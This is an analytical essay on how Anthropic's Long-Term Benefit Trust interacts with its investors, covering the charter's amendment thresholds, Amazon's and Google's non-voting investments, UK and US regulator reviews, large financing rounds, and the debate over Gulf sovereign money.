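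The charter partly tested Stein-Perlman's reasoning. Anthropic had left the percentages out of its announcement, but they turned out not to be embarrassing. In the comments on *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that he now tentatively considered the threshold "super reasonable." Anthropic's silence about the Trust Agreement is therefore only weak evidence that its terms are bad, though the agreement could still contain a much easier way to change the trust. Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, or to let an outsider he trusted read it in confidence and report any serious concerns. He also asked Anthropic to promise to announce major changes to the trust promptly. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, had told him after the first post to expect more information about the company's governance, but the agreement was still unpublished more than two years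 later.

Stein-Perlman's second worry was that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach a supermajority easily. Those two companies had no voting stock, but that does not show who did. Stein-Perlman tried to work this out from public information and gave up, partly because he could not tell which Series C investors had voting shares. The number of holders matters as well as the percentage. If ten investors and founders had nearly all the votes, they could agree on a change quickly, whereas thousands of small stockholders would need a long campaign.

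What those stockholders want also matters. Anthropic's defenders reply that many of its shareholders have a special interest in AI safety, according to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten that appears on the wiki page *AI Lab Watch*. This is plausible for the Series A investors, several of whom were known for that interest and whose stock gives them a separate say on the first route. There is less reason to assume it of the later venture and financial investors.

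At first, Stein-Perlman worried most about the right of the company and some long-term stockholders to enforce the trust. This sounded to him like a straightforward way for them to subvert the trust. How much stock the stockholders needed to hold to have this right, and for how long, was not public.

The usual legal explanation is less alarming. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, which is why the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) provides for an enforcer. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post took enforcement to mean the right to hold the trustees to the trust's purpose, but was unsure whether it included the right to dissolve the trust. Stein-Perlman later reported that an independent person had told him the provision was normal in Delaware and would matter only if the trust broke its rules. He welcomed this but had not verified it.

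Another reader guessed that the holding period was meant to deter raiders. Without it, an investor who thought safety was costing Anthropic money could buy a large stake, force a change of direction, and sell once the price rose. That seems a sensible reason for a holding period, but the reader was thinking of an investor who overrules the trustees, and the published description applies the period only to enforcement.

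Even if enforcement applies only when trustees break the rules, it could give stockholders some leverage. Anthropic wrote that the trust must use its powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances the same three interests that its directors must balance. A group of stockholders could therefore accuse the trustees of neglecting the financial interest. They would probably struggle to win, since the published descriptions give no weights for the three interests and the trustees have wide discretion. But even a failed lawsuit can be a nuisance, and the Trust Agreement might define the trustees' duties more tightly than the public summaries do.

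Some of the dispute was about the word "powerless." One reader objected that a power with legal and political limits is still a power, and estimated a less than 5% chance that a simple majority of investors could easily stop the trust. The reader argued that a US president is not powerless just because Congress can override a veto. Someone else replied that the veto is worth very little to a president whose opponents control a disciplined supermajority. Both comments are reasonable, and they suggest that the trust's strength depends on how easily its opponents could unite.

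If the founders had more than 15% of the votes, investors could not reach the charter's threshold for changing the trust without at least some of them. Founders and investors acting together could reach it fairly easily, and until November 2025 they would have needed only bare majorities of three groups. The trust was therefore better protected against investors who opposed the founders than against the two acting together. The 75% board vote is the main obstacle to such an alliance, if it applies to every way of changing the trust.

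### Why investors might need a way out

Fried and Reiter defend the clause, which they call a "kill switch." Their paper is about people they call guardians, who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They found only three companies that had combined guardians with investors whose interests conflicted sharply with the mission: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little because the company needs money, but Fried and Reiter worry that they might also do too much.

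When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a group of independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. The decision harmed Unilever's investors, as boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. It also led Unilever, in 2022, to give the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

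Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. After the board dismissed Altman, 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, and several safety-minded researchers later quit to start rival companies. Investors could not simply remove the guardians in either case.

On this account, Anthropic's clause protects investors mainly by deterrence. Trustees who know that a supermajority can remove them will avoid anything most stockholders strongly oppose, so stockholders should rarely have to vote. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Fried's prediction that the guardians "have some power" to push things in a certain direction "but they can't go too far."

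Two failures are not much evidence. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted about two decades before it broke down, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if its board had not fired Altman. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Still, the examples show why an investor might hesitate to invest billions of dollars without some way to remove the trustees. Even investors who think such a conflict is unlikely might worry about it, because it could cost them most of their money.

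Fried and Reiter admit that the clause weakens the trustees' ability to pursue the mission and makes them more likely to do too little. But they doubt that investors would use it when humanity really was at risk, because most stockholders would not want to and the rest might fear public criticism or government intervention. They expect stockholders to use it only when the trust's directors are behaving unreasonably and few people would object to their removal.

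That is persuasive for an obvious emergency, but less so for the decisions Anthropic created the trust for, such as whether to delay a model three months for more tests. At that point nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, and the delay is certain to cost money. Investors could sincerely think the directors unreasonable, and might discover their mistake only later. Staff could restrain the investors, as staff restrained OpenAI's board. At least one Anthropic employee has written that abolishing the trust without a good replacement would be a reason to resign.

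The deterrent also depends on a power that nobody has publicly demonstrated. Fried and Reiter write that a supermajority of investors can amend the trust on their own and so "presumably" dismiss the trustees and their directors, but they do not discuss the 75% board vote. If that vote applies to the Trust Agreement as well as the charter, investors have much less protection than the paper assumes, and the trustees have less to fear. Fried told Gioino that the arrangement was still untested and that other companies might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

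## 2023 to 2026: Amazon, Google and other suppliers invest

Amazon and Google could not use the clause that lets stockholders change the trust, because neither held voting stock. They still invested about $41 billion in Anthropic between them before the public offering, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mowshowitz puts the total that Anthropic had raised by October 2026 at $141 billion, so well over a quarter came from two companies that rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models to their cloud customers, and train models that compete with Claude.

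### Promises and payments

The headline figure for a deal like this is usually a maximum. The cash comes later, in instalments or when Anthropic meets certain conditions.

In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion. It paid $1.25 billion that month and $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority, which reviews mergers in the UK. Amazon committed another $4 billion in November 2024, again in instalments. Game Industry Library (2025), summarising one of Amazon's quarterly reports, lists $1.3 billion for the second quarter of 2025 and $1.4 billion planned for the fourth.

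Google, whose stake in Anthropic became public in February 2023, agreed that October to invest up to $2 billion more. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, puts Google's publicly reported investment at $2.55 billion. Citing court papers that surfaced in March 2025, DatacenterDynamics reported that Google had invested more than $3 billion and would lend another $750 million in September 2025.

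Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia joined in late 2025, committing $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports those figures and the much larger commitments that Amazon and Google made in spring 2026. Amazon paid $5 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Google promised up to $40 billion, with $10 billion due immediately.

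| Date | Investor | Announced | Paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Amazon | $4 billion | all of it by March 2024 |
| October 2023 | Google | up to $2 billion | more than $3 billion by March 2025, counting earlier investments |
| November 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion | all of it, in instalments |
| Late 2025 | Microsoft | $5 billion | not stated |
| Late 2025 | Nvidia | $10 billion | not stated |
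| Spring 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion, then up to $20 billion | $10 billion by the end of June |
| April 2026 | Google | $10 billion, then up to $30 billion | at least the first $10 billion |

The investments that Amazon and Google announced add up to roughly $76 billion. A little over half of that had arrived before the offering, about $18 billion from Amazon and $23 billion from Google. Amazon's total matches its known payments of $8 billion under the first two deals and the $10 billion that Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) cites from Amazon's report for the second quarter of 2026. Google's known payments come to only about $14 billion. The other $9 billion or so may have been an early part of the conditional money, or stock that Google bought in ordinary funding rounds.

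The conditions are partly public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, based on contracts Anthropic filed with its S-1, that Google can tie its remaining $30 billion to revenue targets. Amazon's further payments depend on units of computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets and units.

### Notes, non-voting stock and ownership caps

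Amazon invested its first $8 billion through convertible notes that can convert only into non-voting stock. In 2026 it began buying non-voting preferred stock directly. Google, which is owned by Alphabet, used both methods from early on. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google had bought non-voting shares in several batches and also held notes that would convert into more of them.

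The notes were extremely profitable. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon's convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. Each $1 billion lent at the lower price converts into about 478 million shares, which were worth nearly $40 billion at the offering price of $83. At the higher price, $1 billion converts into shares worth about $16 billion. (These prices must refer to the smaller, more numerous shares of 2026. The FTX estate got $30 a share in 2024, when the whole company was worth a small fraction of its later value.)

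Google also agreed in 2023 to cap its stake in Anthropic at 15%, and by March 2025 it held 14%, according to Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*. The figures, which both companies had kept private, became public after the *New York Times* obtained documents that Anthropic had submitted in a US antitrust case against Google. According to the newspaper's report, quoted in Gruber (2026), Google had no voting rights, no board seats and no right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. The CMA mentions no board seat for Amazon either, though it redacted part of its list of Amazon's rights.

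The ceiling limits Google's stock, but Google can still put in more money. It agreed to buy about $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering. If the purchase would take Google past an ownership threshold, the contract provides that Google would receive fewer shares and lend Anthropic the rest of the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

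Amazon's notes can convert only while its stake is at or below 12%. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive this cap for the offering, so it evidently could have. A cap that the investor can waive does little to protect Anthropic. It may benefit Amazon more, perhaps because a smaller stake attracts less attention from regulators. The 12% can't refer to Amazon's total holding after the offering, which was 14.6% and would rise to 23.6% if Amazon converted all its notes.

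### Why a supplier might accept no vote

Antitrust law gives large technology companies a reason to prefer non-voting stock. Newsquawk describes such stock as the established structure for cloud companies' investments in AI developers, and says it has historically kept these deals out of formal merger review. Google had a more specific reason, because the US Justice Department had proposed in its antitrust case against the company that Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Votes and a board seat would have made its Anthropic stake harder to defend. The department had dropped the proposal by the time the size of that stake became public.

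Votes were also worth less at Anthropic than elsewhere, since the trust was due to elect most of the board.

Amazon and Google also gained a customer by investing in Anthropic. The FTC staff call this "circular spending," because the developer spends much of the cloud company's investment on that company's services. By the time of the staff report, Anthropic had publicly committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting anything it promised in return for Amazon's second $4 billion investment. It had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than the $2.55 billion that Google had publicly invested. One cloud company listed the spending commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. According to another document, the downside was limited because the cloud company could resell the equipment or use it itself if the developer ran out of money. The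 FTC removed the names from these documents and also studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, so some of them may not concern Anthropic.

According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has since committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, about six times what Amazon had invested. It has also committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, about five times what Google had paid in before the offering. Calling these contracts "circular" is less accurate, because most of the money will have to come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors. That also makes the contracts more valuable to the suppliers, though Amazon and Google must build and power data centres to earn the revenue.

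The investments also raised the suppliers' reported profits, because accounting rules let them record a gain when Anthropic's value went up. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from Anthropic, compared with $27.5 billion of operating income from retail, cloud computing and its other businesses. When the notes rose in value, Amazon recorded a gain and Anthropic recorded a loss, but the amounts depend heavily on judgment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the two companies' filings and found that their valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

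Suppliers did not need voting rights to get any of these benefits. Voting rights would be more useful to a supplier that wanted to stop Anthropic from competing with the supplier's own models or moving to another company's chips.

### What the regulators found

Under British merger law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal if the investor gains "material influence" over the other company's commercial policy. That influence can come from a supply contract, a loan or the investor's standing in the industry, as well as from votes. The CMA therefore had to consider whether Google could influence Anthropic without voting rights.

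A private side letter, first signed in October 2022 and revised as late as August 2024, gave Google the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA learned of these rights in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. Amazon had similar rights and could also raise concerns with Anthropic about significant issues facing the business.

The CMA thought that rights like these could in principle contribute to influence, but decided on 19 November 2024 that Google had not acquired material influence. Other investors held the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic bought computing power from both Amazon and Google, sold its models through several channels, and kept raising money from a range of investors. None of the agreements required Google's consent to a course of action. The CMA also read many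 internal documents, which showed a lot of contact between the companies, mostly technical, but no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy. Anthropic also told the CMA that, as far as it knew, none of its trustees had ever worked at Google.

The CMA closed the Amazon case in September 2024 without deciding whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Amazon had consistently told the CMA that it had none. The CMA lacked jurisdiction because Anthropic's annual UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies did not together supply 25% of any relevant product or service in the UK.

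In the United States, the FTC ordered Anthropic and four other companies to hand over information in January 2024. Its staff's report a year later describes more intimate relationships than the CMA's decisions do, though again without naming the companies:

- At least one cloud company received advance notice of its partner's important decisions.
- One received weekly data on its partner's revenue trends, along with updates about customers.
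- One planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.
- In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on the cloud company's service level with those it sold directly, and so could not launch a new model by itself first.

If a launch condition like that applied to Anthropic, the company could find it harder to try out a risky model with a few direct customers before offering it more widely. The condition would not force Anthropic to release anything.

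The staff listed issues to watch, including the cost of switching suppliers and the chance that a cloud company would use its partner's confidential information to build competing products, but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported the report in part and dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025) described the report's significance as uncertain under the Trump administration. Lina Khan, who had opened the inquiry as the FTC's chair, was still concerned in the week of the public offering, when she said that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about, Lichtenberg reports.

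The CMA's finding on Google is the best evidence that an investor without votes lacked influence over Anthropic, because the CMA could read internal documents that outsiders cannot. But Anthropic was much smaller then. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that pace, Anthropic would meet the turnover test it failed in the Amazon case if just 0.2% of its sales came from the UK. Its contracts with Amazon and Google are also far larger now.

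### Chips, credit and customers

According to the prospectus, Anthropic must pay the minimum amounts in its contracts with Amazon and Google "regardless of actual usage." Spread evenly, the combined payments would be nearly $7 billion a quarter. If the directors elected by the trust delayed a model for three months of extra safety tests, Anthropic would owe that money whether or not the new model brought in any sales. It would not lose the whole $7 billion, because it would keep selling its existing models. Still, the obligation could influence the board's decision even if Amazon and Google said nothing to the directors.

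Google's revenue targets create a similar pressure. If Anthropic gives up sales for safety, it might also miss the targets on which part of the $30 billion depends. How much this matters depends on the targets, which are secret, and on how badly Anthropic needs the money. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, so a threat to withhold funding would matter less than it would have two or three years earlier.

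Computing power is harder to replace than money. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing capacity. Rijo says this spending turned a quarterly operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. A supplier that fell behind on deliveries could therefore cost Anthropic a lot of money without ending the relationship. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, including Anthropic competitors they have invested in.

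Switching is slow as well as expensive, because engineers adapt models to the chips they run on. Amazon announced in its first-quarter 2026 results that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI start-ups. He had a reason to emphasise the damage, because the Justice Department's proposal threatened Google's investment. Even so, his statement is an unusually direct admission of dependence. It seems to conflict with the CMA's finding that Anthropic had avoided relying on a single supplier, but they could both be true, because a company with two main suppliers can avoid relying entirely on either and still be in serious trouble if it loses one.

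Anthropic has since spread its purchases more widely. Rijo puts its total commitments for computing power in the amended S-1 at $895.4 billion. Minimum payments to Amazon and Google make up about 26% of that, and the other suppliers include Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Akamai. Buying from more suppliers reduces the leverage of any one of them, but it adds to the total that Anthropic must earn from customers. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026.

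Some suppliers also lend. The largest financing contract Rijo found in the exhibits is with the chip company Broadcom, which agreed in March 2026 to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent for its equipment, so Anthropic receives no cash. Interest at 9% a year is added to the debt each quarter, or 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". If Anthropic left a $1 billion note unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%. Lenders commonly use a penalty rate to discourage borrowers from breaking their promises, and this one gives Broadcom some power over Anthropic's conduct without a seat on the board.

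Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to many of Anthropic's customers. A business can buy Claude through its existing account with one of them, and the cloud company then bills the business, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

| Period | Share of Anthropic's revenue from cloud marketplaces |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | 11% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | 47% |
| January to September 2026 | 44% |

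Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that these arrangements let the cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms. They could use that information to sell their own models to the same customers. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as simultaneously its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and says the resulting conflicts are hard to foresee or prevent. Risk warnings in a prospectus tend to be broad because a company can be sued over risks it omits, so these warnings are not evidence that any of the three has abused its position. But a cloud company could raise its fees or promote a competing model more heavily, and Anthropic would find it hard to move nearly half its sales elsewhere quickly.

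At the offering price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Either company could lose more on its shares by harming Anthropic than it gained in sales of its own models. They also compete with each other for Anthropic's business. Their financial interest in Anthropic's success makes open sabotage unlikely, but it also gives them reason to want Anthropic to grow quickly, and the trust was meant to balance that kind of commercial pressure.

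Tech Monitor reported in 2024 that Amazon must receive the first notice of any potential change of control at Anthropic and then has a set time to make a counteroffer. UKTN (2024) also reported the right to notice. Amazon's right is weaker than a veto, but another bidder might hesitate to spend months on an offer that Amazon could then try to beat. The trustees also get advance notice of such a sale, but they have no money for a counteroffer.

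## 2024 to May 2026: large rounds from financial investors

Venture funds, asset managers and sovereign funds could profit only from their shares, while suppliers could also profit by selling Anthropic chips or renting it cloud services. The financial investors' terms therefore show the trust's effect on fundraising better than the suppliers' deals do. Between March 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic announced four large rounds totaling $111.5 billion. The trust's right to elect three of the five directors had taken full effect in November 2024, before any of these rounds.

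### From the FTX shares to the Series H

Anthropic sold financial investors very little new stock in 2024. They mostly bought existing shares from the FTX estate, and their money went to FTX's creditors. Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*, a data page from a marketplace for private shares, lists two small issues in March 2024, worth $270 million together at a valuation of $18.4 billion. It lists Amazon, Google and Spark Capital as buyers. The page's only other entries for the year are investments by Amazon.

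The next four rounds were far larger. The last column divides the amount raised by the post-money valuation.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Post-money valuation | Lead investors | Share of the company sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series E | 3 March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners | 5.7% |
| Series F | 2 September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ | 7.1% |
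| Series G | 12 February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue | 7.9% |
| Series H | 28 May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | 6.7% |

Most of the Series E investors that Anthropic named were venture firms. Lightspeed invested $1 billion, according to VentureBeat. At that valuation, the investment bought about 1.6% of the company. For the Series F, Anthropic (2025) listed a broader group that included BlackRock, T. Rowe Price, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, invested in that round and then led the next one with the investment firm Coatue.

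Suppliers provided part of the money in the last two rounds, so adding these rounds to the suppliers' investments would count that money twice. The Series G total that Anthropic (2026) announced includes "a portion" of the $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia had already committed. The Series H total includes $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier, of which Anthropic (2026) attributed $5 billion to Amazon. The other $10 billion is probably from Google, whose first payment under its April 2026 deal was exactly that amount.

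Excluding the suppliers' money, the four rounds raised between $81.5 billion and $96.5 billion. This total still includes some investment by companies with other business interests in Anthropic, such as the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix.

Anthropic named 28 financial investors in the Series H. Together they invested at most $50 billion, so on average each bought less than 0.2% of the company. An investor with a stake that small has little chance of negotiating a change to who elects the board.

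### How higher valuations limited dilution

Anthropic sold just under 10% of itself for $450 million in the Series C of 2023. Three years later, it sold a smaller percentage for $65 billion in the Series H. Investors valued the company at $58 billion before the Series E investment and $900 billion before the Series H investment. Raising $65 billion at the Series E valuation would have given the new investors 53% of the company.

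Anthropic sold a small share of itself in each round, but together the rounds diluted existing stockholders. A stockholder who owned 10% just before the Series E and bought no more shares would have owned about 7.5% after the Series H. The stake's value would have risen from $5.8 billion to $73 billion, so few stockholders would have objected to the dilution.

If every share voted, founders who started with 20% of the votes would have had just over 15% after all four rounds. That is barely enough to block a change to the trust under the charter's second route, which requires 85% of all votes. If the company had instead raised $65 billion at once at the Series E valuation, they would have had about 9%. High valuations therefore helped preserve the founders' veto, as did sales of non-voting stock.

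Dividing the amount raised by the valuation understates the number of new shares. Forge Global lists about 264 million shares in the Series H, or 16% of the company at the round's main price of $589.01. The count is high because 163 million of those shares are priced at only $20.93 or $50.48. Those prices are about ten times the $2.09 and $5.05 at which Amazon's notes convert into the smaller shares of late 2026, so these shares very likely came from old loans converting into stock. If so, the dilution came from the suppliers' early deals, and the buyers of the Series H did not get the low prices. The conversion would not have diluted anyone's votes, because those notes convert only into non-voting stock.

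### What the investors received

Forge Global lists the same payment terms, known as "1x non-participating," for the preferred stock in all four rounds. Holders can either get their investment back before common stockholders are paid or convert their shares into common stock. If a buyer had paid $500 billion for Anthropic soon after the Series H, that round's investors could have taken back their $65 billion instead of converting to a 6.7% share worth about $34 billion. Preferred stock usually converts into common stock when a company goes public, so this protection mainly covers a sale or a failure before then.

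The stock also carries a 6% non-cumulative dividend. If the board skips the dividend one year, it is not owed the next, so a fast-growing company may never pay it.

It is less clear which of the shares carried votes. Forge Global divides most of the Series G stock into two series of similar size, G-1 and G-2, both priced at $259.14. The main Series H stock is divided similarly, as is the Series C, in which some shares carried votes and some did not. The later divisions probably also separated voting from non-voting shares, though Forge Global does not list voting rights. If so, investors paid the same price for both kinds. They may have thought the votes were worth very little, or some may have preferred not to have them, as Amazon and Google apparently did.

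Financial investors still had only one board seat, the preferred stockholders' seat created with the Series C. Anthropic listed its seven directors in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. They included Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital but no partner from the firms that led the Series E, F or G.

The March 2025 version of the charter gave the preferred holders' director more power than a single vote. Under a clause that was absent from the September 2023 version, the board may need the approval of either that director or at least 61% of all directors for certain matters set out in a separate Investors' Rights Agreement.

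| Board | Directors the trust can elect | Their share of the board | Votes needed without the preferred holders' director |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five directors | 3 | 60% | 4 |
| Seven directors | 4 | 57% | 5 |

On a board of either size, the trust's directors are one vote short of acting on these matters alone, so they need the support of the investors' director or another director the trust did not elect.

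How much this matters depends on the agreement, which Anthropic had not published by then. Such lists often protect investors against heavy borrowing, deals between a company and its own executives, and similar actions. If this list also covers dismissing the chief executive, the investors gained a real check on the trust, which they can use without the supermajority needed to amend the charter.

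On 11 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) warned that any transfer of its preferred or common stock without the board's approval was void. Investors who came to dislike the trust therefore needed the board's approval to sell their shares, and a hostile buyer could not quietly collect enough votes to challenge the trust.

### What investors said about the trust

Anthropic's announcements of its Series F, G and H rounds quote seven representatives of the firms that led those rounds. None of the seven mentioned the trust.

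Three came fairly close. In September 2025 Divesh Makan of ICONIQ said his firm's investment showed its belief in the "values" of Dario Amodei and his team, and praised leaders focused on the long term. In February 2026 Choo Yong Cheen of GIC said Anthropic had set a new standard for "safety, performance, and scale" that would drive its long-term success. In May 2026 Neil Mehta of Greenoaks said he had rarely seen a company's culture, mission and commercial momentum reinforce each other so completely.

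The other four were Philippe Laffont of Coatue, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter, Marc Stad of Dragoneer and Alfred Lin of Sequoia. They talked about growth, technical progress and business customers.

The silence is weak evidence of what these investors thought, because a company chooses which quotations to put in its press release. Still, when Makan and Mehta praised the mission, they praised the people running the company. Anthropic created the trust partly because good intentions might not survive commercial pressure, and investors who admire the founders may not want anyone to be able to replace them.

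More open discussion of the trust as a risk began after Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June 2026. It came from people writing for prospective buyers, not from the funds that had already invested. In *Anthropic's S-1*, written on 4 June for Augment, a firm that deals in private shares, Smalera (2026) contrasted Anthropic with technology companies whose founders hold extra votes. He said Anthropic was asking buyers to accept oversight by a trust "whose mandate is explicitly not shareholder return." This is slightly overstated, because the trust is supposed to ensure that the company balances stockholders' interests with other interests. InterCapital, an investment firm, called the arrangement an "explicit, codified subordination of voting power" and listed it among the questions to resolve before setting a price.

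The most detailed assessment came from a market analyst at the data company PitchBook. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, published on 9 June, gave the company 8.0 out of 10 for "governance optionality," compared with 8.2 for the business as a whole. Rolfes liked the fact that Anthropic was a single company, which made it simpler than OpenAI. But he expected the governance score to land anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5 once the S-1 was public, the widest range of his five categories. He gave three reasons, which he called "binary unknowns":

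- whether Anthropic had completed its "conversion"
- whether a dual-class share structure would give Dario and Daniela Amodei control
- whether the trust would keep its status

The first is puzzling because Rolfes elsewhere describes it as a conversion to a public benefit corporation, which Anthropic already was. The other two were real uncertainties, and he listed founder control through dual-class shares as a reason to hold less of the stock.

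Governance makes up a fifth of Rolfes's overall score, so the worst governance result in his range would have lowered the overall score only from 8.2 to 7.7. He made no separate deduction for governance when he estimated a fair price. In his base case Anthropic was worth between $550 billion and $875 billion, 9% to 43% below the valuation Series H investors had just paid. His doubts were about profit margins and future revenue.

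### The argument over Gulf money

Anthropic's most public dispute about its investors was over who they were. In 2024 the company ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer of the FTX shares, though an Abu Dhabi fund bought the largest block. That October, Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly because AI could otherwise help authoritarian governments overpower democracies or abuse their own people.

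In July 2025 WIRED obtained a Slack message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He conceded that the investments would enrich "dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it," but he thought it would be hard to run a company on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the message with his earlier essay.

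His argument was mainly about competition. He estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, reports that he would have preferred the whole industry to refuse. But other companies were drawing closer to Gulf governments, in what he called a "race to the bottom," and he thought abstaining alone would put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

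Amodei proposed keeping the investments "purely financial" so that no government gained leverage over the company. He said this might not work, because an investor that might contribute to the next round has "some soft power" even if its shares carry no rights, and because Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to something more.

Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the message as a sign that even a company known for its ethics would give them up to pay for data centres. About six weeks after the leak, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority as a significant investor in the Series F. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that the company had previously ignored.

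The Qatari fund invested again in the Series G. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led that round and then took part in the Series H. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser. In June 2026 The Intercept (2026) accused Anthropic of inconsistency. It read a paper Anthropic had published in May as presenting AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments in general, yet Anthropic's objections seemed to stop at China.

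The sums were probably small relative to Anthropic's valuation. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing an investment of "hundreds of millions of dollars" in the Series G. Anything below $1 billion would have bought less than 0.3% of Anthropic. A stake that small would have given MGX no realistic way to control the company through votes, but the money would also have made little difference to whether Anthropic stayed at the frontier. The case for accepting it depends on the much larger investments that might follow, and the prospect of those investments gives an investor soft power.

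The trust offers limited protection against this kind of influence. It restricts what investors can do with their votes, but an executive who hopes for another billion dollars may avoid offending an investor who has no votes. The trustees had a right to advance notice of a share sale only if the stock carried at least half of the total votes, so purchases like these would not have triggered it. Anthropic's announcements of the three rounds mention no role for the trustees in deciding whose money to take. Directors elected by the trust could have objected, but they would have faced the same competitive argument that persuaded Amodei.

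### Why high valuations leave the trust's cost unknown

Investors were willing to buy shares in a company with the trust at a valuation of $965 billion. The cost of the trust cannot be known, because nobody can observe the price they would have paid for the same company without it.

A large discount for the trust could easily go unnoticed. Rolfes assumes that buyers want a return of 12% a year. If the trust led them to ask for 12.5%, his method would value the same future profits about 7% lower, a difference of about $67 billion for a company of this size. Without that discount, the Series H investors would have received 6.3% of the company for their money instead of 6.7%. Rolfes's base case alone spans $325 billion, so no analyst could identify the trust's effect on the price.

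Rapid revenue growth also makes the rounds hard to compare. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $5 billion in August 2025, $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion in May. Investors valued the company at about 37 times that figure in the Series F, 27 times in the Series G and 21 times in the Series H. Investors generally pay a lower multiple as a company gets bigger, so the decline alone doesn't show a growing discount for the trust.

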